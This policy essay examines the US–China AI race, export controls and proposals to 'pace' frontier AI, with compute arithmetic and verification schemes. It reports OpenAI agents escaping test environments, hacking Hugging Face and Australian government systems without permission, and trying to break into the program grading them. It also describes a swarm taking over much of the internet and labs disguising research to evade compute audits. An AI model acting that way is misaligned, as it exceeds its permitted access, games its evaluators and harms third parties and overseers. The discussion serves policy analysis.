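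Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up. China had plenty of talent and was ahead in electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone. It lagged seriously only in compute. The best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and American companies were probably producing about a hundred times as many. Chhabra urged the administration not to allow sales of the H200 to China and compared any loosening of the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization. Trump approved the sales six days later.

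Chhabra also warned that America "can sprint ahead on developing frontier AI models" and still lose "the marathon for durable strategic advantage". He thought the country also had to spread its AI around the world and adopt it at home, especially in the armed forces. By his account, China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. American forces might run out of critical munitions within weeks. If he is right, having the best model would not be enough for dominance, and the United States would need to rebuild its factories to benefit fully from its lead.

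Chhabra accused the Chinese Communist Party of seeking "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, and later offered the senators recommendations to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". He presumably meant something more benign by "dominance" the second time, but a Chinese official has little reason to assume that.

Anthropic would gain commercially from what Chhabra recommended. His testimony cited a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025. A year later, according to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. But Anthropic has also given up business on the same grounds. Chhabra testified that it was the only frontier company to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

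### OpenAI's shrinking lead

OpenAI has cited China mainly to argue that Washington should help American companies build. When the White House asked for suggestions for the Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI replied that DeepSeek's success showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted material, and help with infrastructure. It also wanted export controls that would help spread American AI as well as hold China back.

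In October 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to help add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, and warned of an "electron gap" with China. The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, though it was in fact well behind. China does have an advantage in electricity, but OpenAI's requests also roughly match the commercial interests of any company that plans to build enormous data centres and train models on other people's writing.

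Amodei based his argument on the United States being able to keep its advantage, while OpenAI based its argument on the risk of losing it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked the government to take over AI development.

### Huang and Sacks on dependence

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the controls are counterproductive. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. A large share of the world's AI developers are Chinese, and Huang wants them to write software for Nvidia's chips so that American hardware remains the standard. He argues that if they cannot buy American chips, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei could then sell its whole system to other countries.

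Sacks has made a similar case inside the government. He has argued that market share is the best measure of who is winning, which fits the commercial meaning of dominance. In August 2025 he also wrote that the leading models were clustering at similar levels, whereas people who predicted a rapid takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. If no company can pull away, no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage, so selling China some chips does not risk losing one. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this argument harder to defend than it was in 2025, although several American labs still have models of similar quality.

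Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, which brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Sacks is a venture capitalist who needed ethics waivers to work on AI policy because of his investments. According to Rhodium Group, he and Elon Musk questioned claims after the Megaspeed leaks that the company's executive was a Chinese spy. Sacks suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI partly motivated the attacks, and called his fall a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

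A practical problem with the argument for dependence is that Beijing does not want to be dependent, and it discourages its labs from buying Nvidia chips even when Washington allows the sale. Responding to Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chhabra told the senators that the only addiction the Party would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

Leverage also tends to disappear once a government uses it. Chinese companies were renting American chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale, consistent with Huang's argument, and in November Washington restricted the practice with 90 days' notice. The restriction demonstrated American power over Chinese labs, but it also gave Beijing a strong reason never to depend on American compute again.

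Rhodium Group thinks that hawks and doves on export controls, as well as Beijing, underestimate the downsides of their own policies. The hawks give up Chinese revenue and some of their own speed at the frontier to protect the lead. The doves give up tighter controls in the hope that China's dependence will give the United States influence, and China gives up better chips to become self-reliant. Rhodium adds that anyone who considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous enough to need speed limits also has a reason to slow China, since the United States could not otherwise risk limiting itself. The hawks' argument therefore no longer depends on winning.

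### How the commercial race looks from Beijing

American labs mostly race against each other, and would continue to do so even if China had no AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI were at most a few months apart in 2026, and each would lose customers and investors if it fell behind. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors pay that much only for a company they expect to stay near the front.

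Chinese officials could still see this as a national sprint. Satellites would show the same enormous data centres whether or not the United States was sprinting. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House, although it was a privately funded plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. His officials speak of global dominance, and the head of a leading lab has written about a world in which only the United States and its allies have the strongest AI. The new federal vocabulary adds to the impression of a sprint. Chinese has no capital letters, so a White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" would probably be translated as an accord on superintelligence.

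Private ownership of American AI labs would not necessarily reassure Chinese analysts. In June, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic shut off its newest models for everyone, which showed how quickly Washington can direct a lab. A sprint might begin with a similar order, after the companies had built the data centres and trained the models. China's government expects its technology companies to serve national goals, and its officials may well assume that Washington expects the same of American companies.

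There is also a good deal of evidence against a sprint. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and fought it in court, which would be odd if the government were counting on one of the country's best labs to reach superintelligence first. Washington has agreed to consider H200 sales, and American labs let the public use many of their best models within months of training them. There is little direct evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh this evidence.

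Chinese leaders might not care much whether the US government or a company started the race to superintelligence. If an American company built superintelligence for commercial reasons, the US government could still take control of it afterwards, so China would face much of the same danger. The main difference is that a national project could move faster, because it could pool the chips of competing labs that would otherwise repeat each other's experiments.

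The race is also harder to stop because Trump has not ordered it. If he had ordered a sprint, he could offer to end it in return for Chinese concessions. He cannot make that offer on behalf of six companies that have promised only to police themselves, unless Congress lets him limit what they train or he stretches his existing powers. Until then, the clearest sign that the commercial race had become a sprint would be the labs pooling their chips, or all of them stopping sales of their best models at the same time.

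## Could the lead be spent on caution instead of speed?

Weeks before they signed Trump's voluntary accord, the heads of several AI companies publicly backed pacing, which means advancing frontier AI more slowly than is possible but not stopping. This is viable for the United States only if it doesn't hand the lead to China. Supporters think the compute lead makes that possible. A country with several times its rival's chips can use some of them for other things and still keep up.

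### The price of keeping up

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it. In this version of pacing, labs would run their research below maximum speed, perhaps under a cap on research compute, but would keep deploying AI. They could use the freed chips for safety work, security and serving customers.

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's research with 29% of its own research chips (1 ÷ 3.5). Parrack also suggests that the United States could use twice as much compute for research as China and still extend its lead. If speed grows with the square root of compute, the American lab would then be 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one, and its lead would grow by five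 months a year, compared with nearly eleven at 3.5 times the compute.

| Share of its research chips the American lab uses | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Change in the lead over a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.9 | 11 months longer |
| 57%, twice the Chinese lab's research compute | 1.4 | 5 months longer |
| 29%, the same as the Chinese lab | 1.0 | None |
| 23%, under a strict cap | 0.9 | 1 month shorter |

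The last row applies Larsen and Dean's cap of 15% of a company's compute, down from 64% in their example. Even this cap would shorten the lead by only about a month a year. The table assumes that both labs now devote the same share of their chips to research, that their AI is equally good, and that nothing leaks.

Parrack thinks pacing might not slow the United States down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Over the summer its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier lab might avoid such setbacks. But a lab running at 1.4 instead of 1.9 loses about three months of progress a year, so it would have to avoid three months of setbacks to make up for its slower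 pace. A lab that only matched its Chinese rival's pace would have to avoid between five and six months. The setbacks in OpenAI's bad year might add up to nearly three months, but probably not to nearly five.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and a misjudged lead

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American labs stay separate. Parrack points out that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American lab could still match it. If the United States has 9 units of compute split equally among five labs and China has 1, this would take 28% of each lab's chips, so moderate pacing would remain feasible. A 15% cap would reduce the lead much faster than before, because each lab would have only about half the Chinese project's research compute and would lose about three months of its lead every year.

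Export controls might also fail while American labs were holding back. In Rhodium Group's worst forecast, the United States has only three times China's compute in 2030. If the ratio between individual labs fell in proportion, an American lab would have about 1.2 times the compute of its counterpart and would need 86% of its research chips to keep up, leaving very little for caution. But a decline like this would take years, and the United States could loosen a cap as its lead shrank. The risk of such a decline is still a reason for labs to do their careful work early, while their lead is largest.

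The third danger is that the United States misjudges its lead and China gets ahead. Recent estimates of the capability lead range from six to nine months, so an error of three months is quite possible. An American lab that found itself three months behind could put its reserved chips back into research and, at 1.9 times the Chinese lab's speed, catch up in about three and a half months. That is a good answer if AI improves gradually, but it might take too long if the Chinese lab had meanwhile begun an intelligence explosion.

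### Alexander's one or two per cent

Blogger Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) makes a narrower argument, based on an estimate of what laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost. These laws focus on published safety policies, whistleblower protection, and tests of whether models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits run such tests: METR, which spends perhaps $5 million a year, and Apollo Research, which spends perhaps $15 million. Alexander assumed a company would spend $25 million on the same work, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost.

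People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the real figure to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and technology that tracks the location of chips, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next. A tenfold American lead would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1. That is a loss of ten days if compute doubles every year, or five days if it quadruples.

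Alexander compared this with the effect of chip sales. Citing the Institute for Progress, he wrote that smuggling at its usual rate would cut the American advantage in new compute for 2026 from 31:1 to 10:1, and that exports of a good Nvidia chip would cut it to about 2:1. He found it odd that some of the people most worried about safety rules supported selling the chips.

Alexander's estimate covers testing and paperwork but not pacing. He wrote that a time might come when people seriously considered rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and less than a year later the head of Anthropic was asking for such rules. His other point has held up better. He thinks China hopes to win by using slightly worse AI in factories, robots and drones, while better American models answer questions in data centres. Pacing could help the United States compete on putting AI to use. In Larsen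 and Dean's example, the company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) found empirical evidence that AI companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated research.

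Dario Amodei went further in September. At the start of the year he had thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) he wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

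He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

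His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, had already dissented.

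At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

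During a 75-day wait, the lab continues to work with its older models, so it loses only the extra progress the new model would have added. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the lab loses about 15 days of progress at its current pace. If it would make research three times as fast, the lab loses 150 days. The rule would therefore delay the lab little while AI improves gradually and a great deal once an intelligence explosion begins, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down and when falling behind China would matter most.

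Amodei combines these limits with tighter export controls. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now backs three export control bills and says the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

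### A gift to China or to Anthropic

Supporters of pacing disagree about what it means. Parrack would limit the speed of research, Lifland and colleagues would control when AI above a given capability level is developed, and Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that while nobody knows what pacing would involve, opponents will attack proposals nobody made and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing soon.

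*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hinder both. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy agrees with Trump, who said in response to Amodei's essay that whoever wins AI wins.

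The point about open-weight models is good, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. Rules that require someone to stay in charge of each model would be hard to apply to it, and extra compute would not fix this. The point about superintelligence is weaker, because it treats any reduction in American speed as a Chinese gain. If an American lab can do research 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it can slow down a good deal before the rival gains on it. Slower American progress could also slow China down. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

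Others suspect that Anthropic is serving its own interests, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leader has reason to favor a rule that slows everyone down. When Anthropic announced its own delay, its shares rose about 8%, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

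Anthropic's commitments bind only Anthropic so far, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. The law Amodei proposes would also apply to Anthropic, and government enforcement would partly answer Karpf's objection. But Anthropic has not slowed down much yet. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require.

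### Caution at home and denial abroad

Rhodium Group argues that the United States can safely limit itself only if someone also slows China down. American caution would then depend on keeping chips from China, which is a problem for the whole approach.

The same arithmetic shows how strong the connection is. Let *R* be an American lab's compute divided by its Chinese rival's, and *f* the share of its research chips that a cap lets it use. If the Chinese lab does not slow down, the American lab keeps up as long as

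*f* × *R* ≥ 1

Under the 15% cap, *f* is about 0.23, so *R* must be at least 4.3 for the cap not to reduce the American lead. It is now about 3.5. The November rule on remote access might make up the difference by itself. If it deprived every Chinese lab of a quarter of its chips, the largest share that remote access reportedly supplied, *R* would rise to 4.7.

Export controls do make pacing easier, and Amodei is consistent when he asks for both. But Rhodium's "only" is too strong, because the condition assumes Chinese labs make progress on their own. If they mostly learn from American models, as the slow growth of the capability lead suggests they may, they slow down when the American labs do, whatever the value of *R*. An agreement under which China also slowed down would work too.

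Export controls also make such an agreement harder to reach. If a Chinese lab loses a quarter of its chips so that an American lab can work more carefully, China bears part of the burden of that caution but has no say in whether the Americans use the time as they promised. China might even be safer as a result, since an AI that escaped human control in California could do enormous damage in Shanghai, but its leaders would have to believe that safety was the real purpose of the controls.

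### Beijing's answer, the hotline and Trump's refusal

Chinese officials and commentators showed little sign in September of believing that the United States would use its lead to be cautious. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, compute and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

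These are public statements in a state newspaper, so they may not reflect what officials think privately. But Xiang describes the plan accurately, since Amodei does want cooperation and containment at the same time.

Some American analysts suspect China of the same trick. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind and would gain from slowing others while it tries to speed up. It compares this to German behaviour under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. It also thinks methods for counting and capping weapons do not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs.

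The two governments have nevertheless made some progress. Before a dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss their fears of losing control of AI and begin talking about how to moderate the pace of its development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Trump hosted Xi for a state visit that month, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his second essay. But by 2 October, Trump had turned down calls for joint work on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

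A hotline could still prevent a disaster. OpenAI's agents have already got into government systems in Australia without permission. If similar agents broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack, and a quick call could correct the mistake. But a hotline deals with accidents after they happen. Neither government would learn from it how fast the other's labs are moving, so the United States couldn't use it to show that it is holding back.

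### The reserve that frightens a rival

A leader that paces itself keeps a large reserve of chips, which it could use to sprint later. An American lab that used 29% of its research chips would advance no faster than its Chinese rival, but it could return to 1.9 times that speed at any time. This ability to speed up protects the United States if it misjudges its lead, and it is also why China would fear the reserve.

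Pacing also becomes less reassuring over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is 24 months of research away at the Chinese lab's speed. An American lab keeping to that speed could get there in about 13 months if it decided to sprint. After a year of restraint, 12 months of research would remain, and a sprint would take only about six and a half. Preventive wars usually start because one side expects the stronger side to break a promise once it is strong enough. A rival with that fear would find the shrinking sprint time more alarming each month.

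The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by limiting Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium, so that Iran would need about a year to make the material for a bomb. Inspectors would probably have noticed before it finished. The equivalent for AI would be to limit chips, but the United States would then lose its reserve. If it keeps the chips, it has to offer China some other evidence of how it uses them.

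### Evidence and commitments that might help

The most developed proposal comes from Larsen and Dean, who want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute and an independent auditor to check the figures. Each company would keep a database of every job its chips run, including the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. It would then add up the entries and report how much compute went to capabilities research, safety research, customers and other uses.

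A company under a binding cap would have good reason to disguise research as something else, and Larsen and Dean accept that the basic audit would not withstand this pressure. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a lab that reported using 15% for research might really be using 21%, and its research would be about 18% faster than it would be at 15%. An error of that size could hide some cheating but not a full sprint. A harder problem is that these audits would inform American officials about American labs, and Beijing would still need a reason to trust the auditors.

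Customers could provide some of that reason. If a company uses half its chips to serve the public, as in Larsen and Dean's example, it can't move most of them to research without cutting people off or raising prices sharply. Chinese analysts could see either change without an inspection. The signal is imperfect because the company could put newly delivered chips into research without affecting its customers.

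Outside evaluators in every lab would help too, especially if they published their findings, although an American nonprofit is unlikely to satisfy Beijing by itself. Alexander notes that tracking the location of chips would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause and would also help the United States stop smuggling. China would presumably welcome only the first use. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and methods that need both, and argues that a slowdown by one side would not work.

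A law would be harder to reverse than a company's promise. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The public is more sympathetic. In an early October poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A president who repealed a legal speed limit to sprint would have to do so openly and against public opinion, so Chinese leaders might find such a limit more convincing than a private assurance.

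None of these measures would give China a reason to slow down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. For chips, this would mean offering to relax export controls if China accepted limits and inspections, and tightening them if it refused. The offer would also give the controls an end point, which they lack in Amodei's version.

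The two countries would then have to agree on what to limit. If each lab could use 15% of its chips for capabilities research, both sides would slow down, but the American lab would still have 3.5 times the research compute and would continue to pull away. If each lab could use the same number of chips, they would advance at about the same speed. The United States would give up its main advantage in research but keep its extra chips for customers, safety work and defence. American negotiators would prefer equal percentages, and Chinese negotiators would prefer equal numbers. Amodei has said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That is easier to promise with equal percentages, but Salib's argument suggests that China would sign only something closer to equal numbers.
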